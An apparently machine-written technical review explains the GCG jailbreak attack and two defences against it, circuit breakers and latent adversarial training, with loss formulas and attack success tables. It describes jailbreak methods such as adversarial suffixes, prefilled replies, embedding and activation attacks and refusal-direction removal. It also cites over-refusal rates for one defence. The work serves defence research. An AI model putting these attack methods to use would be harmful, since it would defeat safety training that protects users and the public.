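# Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training as defences against GCG jailbreaks

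## The GCG attack and how defences against it are scored

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, through trial and error. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a short string that makes a model start to answer a harmful request when added to the end of that request. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, which two research groups published in June and July 2024, train a model to resist such attacks by working on its internal activations. Both groups measured single-digit success rates for GCG against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, after training it with their defences. Interpreting those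 figures requires knowing what GCG optimises and how researchers decide that an attack has worked.

### Activations and refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update to every token's vector and adds it to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer; some papers call it a latent or an internal representation. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

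In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, until it refuses harmful requests. This training doesn't include attacks on the model, and the knowledge needed to answer stays in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that fine-tuning suppresses unwanted capabilities rather than removing them. The suppression can be easy to undo. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in open chat models depends on a single direction in the space of activations, and that subtracting this direction switches refusal off, according to *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026). A jailbreak therefore only has to stop the refusal from starting, without teaching the model anything.

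### How GCG searches

Let x be the harmful request, s the suffix that the attacker may choose, and y an opening in which the model agrees to help. GCG looks for the suffix with the lowest loss

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

where p(y | x, s) is the probability that the reply begins with y. That probability is a product with one factor for each token of y, each factor conditional on everything before it, so the loss is low only when the whole opening has become likely.

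Trying every possible suffix is infeasible. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are 128,000²⁰, or roughly 10¹⁰², possible suffixes of 20 tokens. About 2.6 million suffixes (20 positions times 128,000 tokens) differ from a given one in a single token, and a full GCG run in the 2023 experiments tested only about a tenth that many suffixes.

GCG needs to test only a small fraction of the possible token swaps because it uses the model's gradients to choose candidates. It represents each suffix token as a vector with a one at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to this vector estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the loss would fall if that token took the position. Because this estimate is a linear approximation to a nonlinear function, GCG uses it only to shortlist tokens for each position.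 It then samples swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting suffix to get the true loss, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. It repeats this process for a fixed number of rounds, computing new gradients each time.

An attacker can also minimise the summed loss over many requests to find one suffix that works on most of them. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new ones. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks in advance which position to change, reached 35%. Suffixes made on small open models also worked on some commercial models whose weights the attackers had not seen. With several suffixes to try per request, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

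GCG optimises the opening of a reply rather than its harmfulness. Zou and colleagues expected that a model which had begun to comply would carry on, and in their experiments it usually did. They recognised that a suffix could also make agreement likely by changing the subject, so they chose openings that restate the request. This precaution does not always work. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), GCG got two Qwen models to comply, but on unrelated topics such as Marvel characters and fitness tips, and their average harmfulness scores stayed below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

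### Who decides that an attack worked

Researchers summarise an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a reply that a grader counts as harmful. The oldest kind of grader is a list of refusal phrases, and an attack counts as successful if the reply contains none of them. This method takes little compute but is badly misleading, particularly for GCG. Cakar and colleagues ran GCG briefly against Llama-2-7B-Chat and scored the same replies in several ways. Phrase matching gave an ASR of 76%, while a grading model trained to recognise harmful replies gave 0%. Phrase matching also gave 39% when there was no attack.

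That grading model came from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark designed to make results comparable across papers. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and its first release compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. It fixes details that earlier papers had left open, such as the length of the reply that the grader sees, which Mazeika and colleagues found could alone shift ASR by up to 30%. HarmBench's grader, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the result is wrong, in order to measure the safeguard separately from the model's competence.

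In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) argue that jailbreak developers often exaggerate their results. They found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. Their grader, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and otherwise scores a reply by how specific and convincing it is. A vague or muddled attempt can therefore count as a success on HarmBench but score close to zero on StrongREJECT.

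The measured ASR of GCG depends heavily on the grader, even for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the starting point for both defences. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reported 44.5% using the HarmBench grader and a manual check of its verdicts. Sheshadri and colleagues obtained 59.6% with the HarmBench grader and 19.7% with StrongREJECT. The difference between the two HarmBench figures could come from the manual check, the attack runs or the requests, but the threefold difference between Sheshadri and colleagues' own figures comes from the grader. Even 19.7% may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues read through replies and estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" under StrongREJECT were false positives. A defended model's ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the undefended model's ASR under the same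 grader.

Newer graders still give different scores for the same attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored GCG against Llama 2 at 34% by phrase matching, 4% by a trained classifier and 18% by a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. They also note that success depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. When they sent Llama 2 plain harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak, the StrongREJECT-style grader found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests. HarmBench has the model generate deterministically, so its scores leave out any gain from repeating a request.

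### Adversarial training and R2D2

The obvious defence against an automated attack is adversarial training, which generates attacks on the model during training and teaches the model to withstand them. The method began with image classifiers. Using GCG to train language models this way takes a lot of compute. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU, to produce a single suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters.

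Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), saves time by reusing suffixes across training steps. It maintains a pool of 180 requests, each with an attack suffix. At each step it draws a few from the pool, improves their suffixes with a handful of GCG rounds against the current model, and then updates the model with three losses. One lowers the probability of the opening that GCG optimises for, another raises the probability of a fixed refusal, and the third trains on harmless dialogue to preserve ordinary conversation. Every so often R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, whereas generating fresh suffixes for every step would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours. R2D2 still takes a lot of compute for fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues count 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training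 needs.

The R2D2 model resisted GCG well, with an ASR of 5.9% on HarmBench compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training might have to include several different attacks for the protection to generalise. Zou and colleagues later tested the same model more widely and found an ASR of 7.8% for GCG but an average of 31.7% across all their tests. The model was also more prone to refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal. It refused 10.6% of a sample from real conversations, compared with 2.0% for a standard Mistral model of the same size.

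### What the attacker can touch

Part of that unevenness comes from attacks that reach the model by other routes. A threat model specifies what the attacker can see and change, and five recur in tests of these defences. The percentages below are ASRs from Zou and colleagues' 2024 tests. The comparison is only an approximate before and after, because R2D2 training started from Mistral's base model rather than the Instruct version.

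| Threat model | What the attacker changes | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box prompts (PAIR) | The wording of the request, with only the replies as feedback | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| White-box token search (GCG) | Tokens in the prompt, chosen with the model's gradients | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| Prefilled replies | The first words of the model's own reply | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Embedding-space attack | The input vectors, which need not match any real token | 92.1% | 46.3% |
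| Changes to activations | The residual stream, while the model is running | 73.7% | 30.7% |

PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, needs only a chat window, and R2D2 gave little protection against it. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply compliantly, whereas in prefilling the attacker writes that opening directly. Some commercial interfaces have allowed this, and anyone running an open-weight model can do it. The embedding-space attack minimises the same loss as GCG but is not limited to tokens in the vocabulary, which makes the search far easier. Zou and colleagues call it unrealistically strong and treat it as a proxy for the worst case. That is fair for a model behind a commercial interface, but if a model's weights are public, anyone with the hardware to run it can use all five attacks.

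### GCG in 2026

GCG attacks have become much faster to run. In July 2026 Cakar and colleagues described Soft-GCG, which replaces the search over single tokens with a continuous one. Each position in the suffix starts as a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the weights, and a gradually falling temperature sharpens each blend until one token dominates. A run took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for standard GCG on the same hardware, a 33-fold speedup. Soft-GCG also had a higher ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat, though this was measured by phrase matching. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes another way to reduce computation, in which a small linear map predicts the gradient from the model's activations so that the attacker can skip the backward pass.

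Evidence on whether larger models resist GCG better is mixed. Soft-GCG's success rate on Google's Gemma 3 family fell from 57.7% at 1 billion parameters to 33.6% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. But Cakar and colleagues had limited computing power and again graded by phrase matching, and Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder than it is on Llama 3. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the grader and found a similar decline, from 62.6% on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Its models came from three developers, however, so safety training varied along with size. Mazeika and colleagues compared models within the same family, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no link between size and robustness. A low score may also reflect a weak search.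 In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised GCG-style algorithms that beat 33 existing ones and succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter model with adversarial training.

Transfer to leading commercial models caused much of the alarm in 2023 but looks weaker now. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studies the related problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Suffixes made on a small Qwen model had an ASR of roughly 22% to 36% on other Qwen models but below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

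GCG is still a standard test for new defences, and its loss is the easiest part to replace. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) rewrote the loss to suit the defence it was attacking, which makes its attack adaptive.

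## How circuit breakers and latent adversarial training work

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) avoid the compute-intensive search for GCG suffixes that R2D2 requires. Both assume that jailbreak prompts may look nothing alike but must all put the model's activations into a state that leads to a harmful reply. Training on those states might then protect against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The main circuit-breaker method, representation rerouting (RR), trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. In LAT, an optimiser alters the activations to provoke a harmful reply, and the model learns to refuse anyway.

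### Representation rerouting

RR needs two sets of text. For the circuit-breaker set, Zou and colleagues used a language model without safety training to write harmful requests and replies in many categories, then removed examples that closely resembled HarmBench requests. The retain set holds text that the model should handle as before. It combines ordinary conversations with XSTest, a collection designed to detect models that refuse too readily, and for Llama 3 it also includes correct refusals.

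Training also uses two copies of the model, a frozen reference and one with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices that add a correction to the model's fixed weights. At each step both copies process the same text, and the loss compares their activations at selected layers.

On harmful text, the loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h is the frozen copy's activation for a token, and h′ is the trained copy's activation for the same token. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

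Suppose the original activation is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the adapters change it to (4, 3), the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the loss is still close to its maximum. An activation of (−4, 3) is orthogonal to the original and gives a loss of 0. So does (−3, −4), because ReLU turns its cosine of −1 into 0. Without ReLU, training would keep pushing the activation past a right angle, towards the direction opposite the original. The cosine also does not depend on length, so (8, 6) gives the same 0.96 as (4, 3).

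On harmless text, the loss is the distance between the two activations, L_r = ‖h − h′‖₂, which penalises any change at all. An activation that moves from (1, 2) to (1, 3) has a retain loss of 1. The total combines the two losses with weights that change during training:

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

where t is the current step, T is the number of steps and α is a constant. With α = 10, the weights start near 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 at half time, and finish at 5 and 5. At half time the harmful activation at (4, 3) would therefore add 7.5 × 0.96 = 7.2 to the total, and the harmless one would add 2.5. Early training mostly disrupts the harmful activations, and later steps put more weight on keeping the harmless ones in place.

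Zou and colleagues set α to 10 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They computed the harmful-text loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer up to 20, since later layers cannot affect an activation at layer 20. Training ran for 150 steps with batches of 16 and took 20 minutes on one A100, while R2D2 took 128 GPU-hours on A100s.

### Choosing the harmful text

Refusal training makes it harder to collect the activations RR needs, which occur while a model is producing harmful text, because a harmful request primes a model like Llama 3 to refuse. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept the harmful replies. A reply without its request resembles harmful output already under way, as after a successful jailbreak. Adding such examples cut the average success rate of six attacks by more than half. Some requests apparently remained in the set, because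 the loss described in an appendix to the paper covers the user's text as well as the replies.

The refusals in the retain set protect the model's existing safety training. When Zou and colleagues left them out, attacks succeeded even less often, but the model's general abilities declined.

RR is meant to stop unknown attacks, but this depends on the circuit-breaker set covering the relevant kinds of harm. Zou and colleagues tested this by training separate models on six categories of harmful text. Each model resisted requests from its own category well. Models trained on broad categories, such as illegal activities in general, also resisted requests from other categories better than models trained on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. A developer using RR therefore needs to anticipate roughly what harmful requests people will make, though not the attack methods they will use.

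The loss does not specify what the model should write instead of the harmful reply, and in practice the text tends to break down into nonsense. Zou and colleagues suggested steering the activations towards a refusal or the token that ends a reply, but left both for later work. They also tried a version that leaves the activations unchanged. A small classifier checks them as each token appears, and if it flags any token as harmful, the system stops the reply and substitutes a refusal.

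### RR's ancestor, RMU

RR developed from a method for making models forget hazardous knowledge, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The first version of that paper called the method CUT. It pushed activations on hazardous text along the difference between two prompts, one telling the model that it was a novice in the subject and the other that it was an expert. The later version replaced this difference with a random vector. Its loss on hazardous text is

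L_forget = ‖h′ − k·u‖²

where u is a random vector of length 1 that stays the same throughout training and k is a constant that sets the target's length. A retain loss like RR's holds other activations in place.

RMU moves all hazardous activations to the same destination, whereas RR only requires each one to leave its original direction. With k = 6.5 and u = (0.8, 0.6), RMU's destination is (5.2, 3.9). If the activation (3, 4) moves there, its RMU loss falls to 0, but its RR loss is 0.96 because its direction has barely changed. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, where a random vector is usually close to orthogonal to any particular activation, so RMU's destination is unlikely to lie so close to an activation's original direction.

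In practice, RR's loss is also easier to train with than RMU's. Zou and colleagues found that k needed extensive tuning and that RMU's loss failed to converge on Llama 3. On Mistral, RMU's loss converged and reduced attack success further than RR did, but the model scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability (7.1 compared with 7.5). Stable training and better-preserved abilities are therefore stronger reasons to use RR's loss than its effect on attack success.

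*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing activations regardless of which features they encode, even though different kinds of knowledge can overlap in the same directions. The same criticism seems to apply to RR, which rotates the whole activation, including any information about grammar or topic. This may be why the resulting text is so often meaningless.

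### Untargeted latent adversarial training

LAT keeps the attacker of ordinary adversarial training but moves it inside the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model at one layer into two functions. The first, f, turns the input x into activations, and the second, g, turns those activations into an output. The attacker, which is an optimisation procedure, adds a perturbation δ between the two. Training then solves

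min over θ of max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the model's weights, y is the desired output, L is the usual training loss and ε limits the size of the perturbation. This version is untargeted, because the attacker only makes the desired output less likely and does not aim for any particular bad one.

Casper and colleagues reasoned that a failure may be much easier to trigger by perturbing the model's activations than by searching through prompts, so training against such perturbations could fix problems that developers never discover. They were not trying to stop people who can edit activations. The method is stricter than it needs to be, since some perturbed activations correspond to no possible prompt. To keep the attacks relevant, they clipped each perturbed activation to the range of values in the current batch.

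For Llama-2-7B-Chat they perturbed the residual stream at layer 4 of 32, after finding that attacks on the attention queries, keys and values worked less well. They tested whether training removed unwanted text and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), but did not test jailbreaks. LAT usually did better than adversarial training that perturbed the input embeddings, but in some configurations both kinds of training entrenched a backdoor.

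### Targeted LAT

Casper and colleagues proposed targeted attacks as a next step, and Sheshadri and colleagues put this into practice. Each of their training examples has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful reply ỹ. They generated all three with language models. If P(y) and P(ỹ) are the probabilities of the two replies once the perturbation is in place, the attacker minimises

L_attack = −log P(ỹ) − log(1 − P(y)), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

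It does this by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts δ along the gradient and shrinks it back to length ε whenever it gets too long. If ε is 1 and a step produces (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, the projection reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). With the finished perturbation still in place, the model's weights are updated to minimise the same loss with the two replies swapped:

L_defence = −log P(y) − log(1 − P(ỹ))

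The attack helps by giving training a larger loss to reduce. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and gives the harmful reply with probability 0.01. The defence loss is 0.12, so ordinary refusal training has little left to correct. If a perturbation lowers the first probability to 0.3 and raises the second to 0.6, the defence loss rises to 2.12. The model then has to learn to refuse from a state in which it was likely to comply, and a successful jailbreak might put it in a similar state.

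Sheshadri and colleagues tried perturbing various layers and settled on four spread through the network. In the jailbreak experiments, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit on the size of the perturbation. They perturbed only the request's tokens, because the attacker and the model are optimised for different replies.

A model trained only on the defence loss could learn to refuse everything, so a second loss, computed on harmless conversations without any perturbation, keeps it useful. For Llama 2, the second loss was the ordinary fine-tuning loss on good replies, and for Llama 3 it was a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities differ from those of a frozen copy of the original. The KL penalty generally preserved abilities better. One likely reason is that fine-tuning pulls a strong model towards the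 quality of its training examples, while the KL penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained an untargeted version, in which the attacker only made refusal less likely. It was about as robust as the targeted version in most tests but did much worse against GCG and prefilled replies. Both attacks rely on the model starting its reply compliantly, which is close to what the targeted attack optimises for during training.

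### Adding attacks on the embeddings

The model that Sheshadri and colleagues tested most, RT-EAT-LAT, combines refusal training (RT), embedding-space adversarial training (EAT) and latent adversarial training (LAT). The EAT method comes from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024). During training, an attack adds a small perturbation to the embedding of every token in the request, before the first layer, to make a harmful reply more likely. The model learns to refuse despite the perturbation, using three losses like R2D2's.

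Attacking embeddings is much faster than searching for tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues used 10 attack steps per example, and one update of the model's weights took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2. They limited each perturbation to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. They found that the robustness still carried over to attacks made of real tokens.

It isn't obvious why training against embedding attacks should also protect a model against token attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this question mathematically in a simplified attention model with an added embedding layer. The simplification makes the problem tractable but leaves out much of what a real language model does. Another method, MixAT, adds some token attacks to the embedding attacks at a similar running time,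 according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

The methods differ in whether training includes an attacker and in what the loss on harmful text measures:

| Method | Attacker during training | Goal on harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | None | Activations match a fixed random vector |
| RR | None | Activations are orthogonal to their original values |
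| Embedding-space adversarial training | Perturbs the input embeddings | The model refuses |
| Targeted LAT | Perturbs activations at several layers | The model refuses |

RR trains against harmful activations without using an attacker, and its loss constrains the activations but not the resulting text. LAT trains against an attacker that perturbs the model's activations. Its loss applies to the output text, so it doesn't specify how the activations should change to produce that text.

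### What changes inside the models

Zou and colleagues checked RR's effect by giving the original and trained models the same prefilled opening of a harmful reply and comparing their activations token by token. In Llama 3, the cosine similarity dropped sharply from layer 10 onwards while the model was still processing the opening. It changed little at layer 5, as expected, since the loss applied only at layers 10 and 20. The activation vectors also often became much longer. RR's loss does not require this change, but cannot prevent it because cosine similarity ignores length.

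Mistral reacted the same way to the same opening. But when Zou and colleagues disguised the opening's key word, the break came only after the model had started to write. The cosine then fell slightly, while the activation vectors in later layers grew much longer. They report that a model under attack commonly begins a harmful reply, then turns to nonsense before it reveals anything dangerous. The plots confirm that the mechanism can work as intended, but they cover only three openings, too few to show how reliably it triggers in time.

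The most detailed measurements of LAT come from Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with two versions trained further, one with embedding-space adversarial training and the other with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They calculated the difference in activations within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions that explained most of the variance in these differences. The top two directions explained about 74% of the variance in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding-trained model. Most of the increase over the original came from the second direction, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%. LAT therefore made refusal more concentrated, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to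 spread refusal out.

They then used the average difference as each model's refusal direction, removed it from the activations at every layer, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the models still refused.

| Model | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed | Model's own direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.4% | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| With embedding-space training | 24.0% | 13.7% | 38.1% |
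| With untargeted LAT | 25.8% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

The LAT model refused least often when each model's own refusal direction was removed, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to attacks based on its own activations. But that comparison varies both the model and the direction. When the same direction was removed from all three models, the LAT model refused most often, although its lead over the embedding-trained model was within the margin of error. LAT plausibly makes refusal somewhat more robust but also easier to locate. It is unclear how far this applies to Sheshadri and colleagues' models, which were trained with targeted attacks at four layers.

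### Removal or suppression

Neither set of measurements can show whether a model has lost a harmful capability or only stopped using it. A refusal direction concerns the decision to refuse, not the knowledge needed to answer. Recognising harm also appears to be separate from refusing. Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited in *How Alignment Routes* (2026), showed that models represent harmfulness and refusal in distinct directions. RR's plots concern harmful text itself, but they show only that activations changed on the openings tested. With the disguised word, Mistral could still begin the harmful reply. RR also leaves the original weights fixed beneath its adapters, and 20 minutes of training seems unlikely to have erased what those weights store.

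Research on unlearning has tested for removal more directly. *The WMDP Benchmark* trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the answers to hazardous questions from the activations of models that had undergone CUT. The probes did barely better than chance at every layer, which the paper took as evidence that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) also found low probe accuracy for RMU, but it found activations of abnormal size throughout the network. A probe might therefore fail because the activations are scrambled, even if the weights still hold the knowledge.

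Retraining is a harder test, and it often recovered the knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues took models trained to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge and fine-tuned them repeatedly on just two examples from the material that unlearning was meant to remove. Two examples cannot teach a model a whole subject, so any broad recovery must draw on knowledge that was still there. For methods without LAT, including RMU, this fine-tuning recovered an average of 74.7% of the test performance lost to unlearning. With LAT added, it recovered 59.9%. They did not run this test on their jailbreak-resistant models, and they describe their results as supporting, but not confirming, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour.

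## Results on standard benchmarks

A defence is useful if attackers can rarely elicit a harmful capability, even if that capability survives in the weights. Both research groups measured how often attackers succeeded by running a fixed set of attacks on their models before and after training.

### Representation rerouting

Zou and colleagues tested RR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 with nine attacks and with plain harmful requests. They took the requests and the grader from HarmBench and checked the grader's verdicts by hand. The attacks not yet described are a set of hand-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN (which evolves readable jailbreak prompts), TAP-Transfer (which reuses prompts made for a different model) and translations of the requests into six languages. The figures are ASRs in per cent.

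| Test | Llama 3 | Llama 3 + RR | Cygnet | Mistral | Mistral + RR | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 | 14.2 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 21.1 |
| TAP-Transfer | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 85.8 | 17.5 | 68.7 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
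| Translated requests | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Prefilled replies | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 |
| Embedding-space attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 |
| Changes to activations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 |
| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 |

With circuit breakers (RR), GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 and from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral. R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, did better than RR against GCG (7.8%) and translated requests, but its average attack success rate was more than three times as high. On TAP-Transfer and prefilled replies, attack success rates were over 40 percentage points lower with RR. The comparison is rough because R2D2 started from a different model, but gaps that large suggest that training on harmful activations generalises better than training against a single attack.

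The averages depend on which attacks are in the set. On Llama 3, prefilled replies, the embedding-space attack and changes to activations account for two thirds of the original model's total, and all three require more access than an ordinary chat window gives. Across the other seven tests, the average still fell from 17.8% to 2.4%. On both models, RR improved least, proportionally, against PAIR, which can partly adapt to a defence because it rewrites its prompts in response to the model's replies.

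Zou and colleagues describe these attacks as unseen. They did not train RR on any attacks, but they chose its settings using ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, so the attacks were not entirely absent from development.

RR had little effect on general abilities. Llama 3's MT-Bench score went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral's from 7.60 to 7.53, while R2D2 scored 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, Llama 3 fell from 65.6% to 65.0% and Mistral from 59.1% to 58.9%. The largest loss was about two points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can use common sense to predict how a passage continues. RR also reduced compliance from 91.0% to 14.3% on a vision-language model attacked with optimised images, and from 82% to 14% on a Llama 3 agent forced to begin its reply with a function call.

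Cygnet is a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Only the embedding-space attack succeeded against it, with a success rate of 7.9%, and it scored 8.21 on MT-Bench, higher than the original Llama 3. These results don't show what RR would achieve alone. Nine of the paper's ten authors also list an affiliation with Gray Swan AI, the company that offers Cygnet. Their commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to outside tests, which Gray Swan made easier by publishing its circuit-breaker code and models.

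### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two further-trained versions, one given more refusal training and the other given RT-EAT-LAT, which adds attacks on the embeddings and activations to that training. They scored replies with StrongREJECT and averaged each trained model's results over three training runs. Their many-shot test puts a long series of example dialogues before the request and adds a GCG suffix. The figures below are again ASRs in per cent, and the last row is the simple mean of the six tests.

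| Test | Llama 3 | Refusal training only | RT-EAT-LAT, untargeted | RT-EAT-LAT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Prefilled replies | 48.8 | 13.5 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 19.6 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 1.8 |

Refusal training lowered the ASR on GCG from 19.7% to 3.9%, and the two kinds of adversarial training then lowered it to 0.9%. Refusal training alone accounts for 84% of the total drop on GCG and about three quarters of the drop in the average, at a ninth of the compute.

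PAIR is the main exception. Refusal training raised its ASR from 8.9% to 14.3%, while RT-EAT-LAT lowered it to 3.3%. The gap was larger with the HarmBench grader, which scored PAIR at 54.0% on the original model, 60.3% after refusal training and 9.3% after RT-EAT-LAT. So on Llama 3, adversarial training made the most difference against attacks that rewrote the request, and much less against attacks that added a suffix.

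Refusal training did not give Llama-2-7B-Chat the same protection. GCG's ASR was 16.8% on the original model and 21.0% after refusal training, with a standard error of 10.4 points across the three runs. Adding embedding-space training reduced it to 1.9%, and then adding LAT reduced it to 0.7%. Llama-2-7B-Chat is the only model on which Sheshadri and colleagues measured embedding-space training without LAT, so it gives the best estimate of LAT's contribution. That contribution was small on every attack under StrongREJECT, but under the HarmBench grader, adding LAT cut PAIR's ASR from 17.7% to 5.0% and GCG's from 8.0% to 1.8%.

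R2D2 also reached 0.7% against GCG on Llama 2, but it used 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, compared with 9 times for RT-EAT-LAT. RT-EAT-LAT's saving over R2D2 in GPU-hours was smaller, at roughly 36-fold, because the count of passes doesn't reflect how many can run in parallel. RT-EAT-LAT also did better than R2D2 on MMLU, MT-Bench and compliance with harmless requests.

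General abilities still declined somewhat. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 0.638 to 0.613, whereas refusal training alone left it at 0.639. Llama 2's MMLU score fell by only one percentage point, but its MT-Bench score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.633 to 0.586.

Untargeted LAT kept Llama 3's MMLU score at 0.636, but prefilled replies and GCG succeeded more often against the resulting model than against the one with refusal training alone. Adding an attacker to training can therefore make a model less robust to some attacks, depending heavily on the attacker's objective. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that targeted LAT helped remove backdoors without knowledge of their triggers and made unlearning more thorough.

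### Harm categories, languages and probes

In the harm-category experiments by Zou and colleagues, described earlier, Mistral's protection carried over fairly well to other categories. But the full training text covered a wide range of harms, so a low ASR on HarmBench is weaker evidence about a kind of harm that the training text leaves out.

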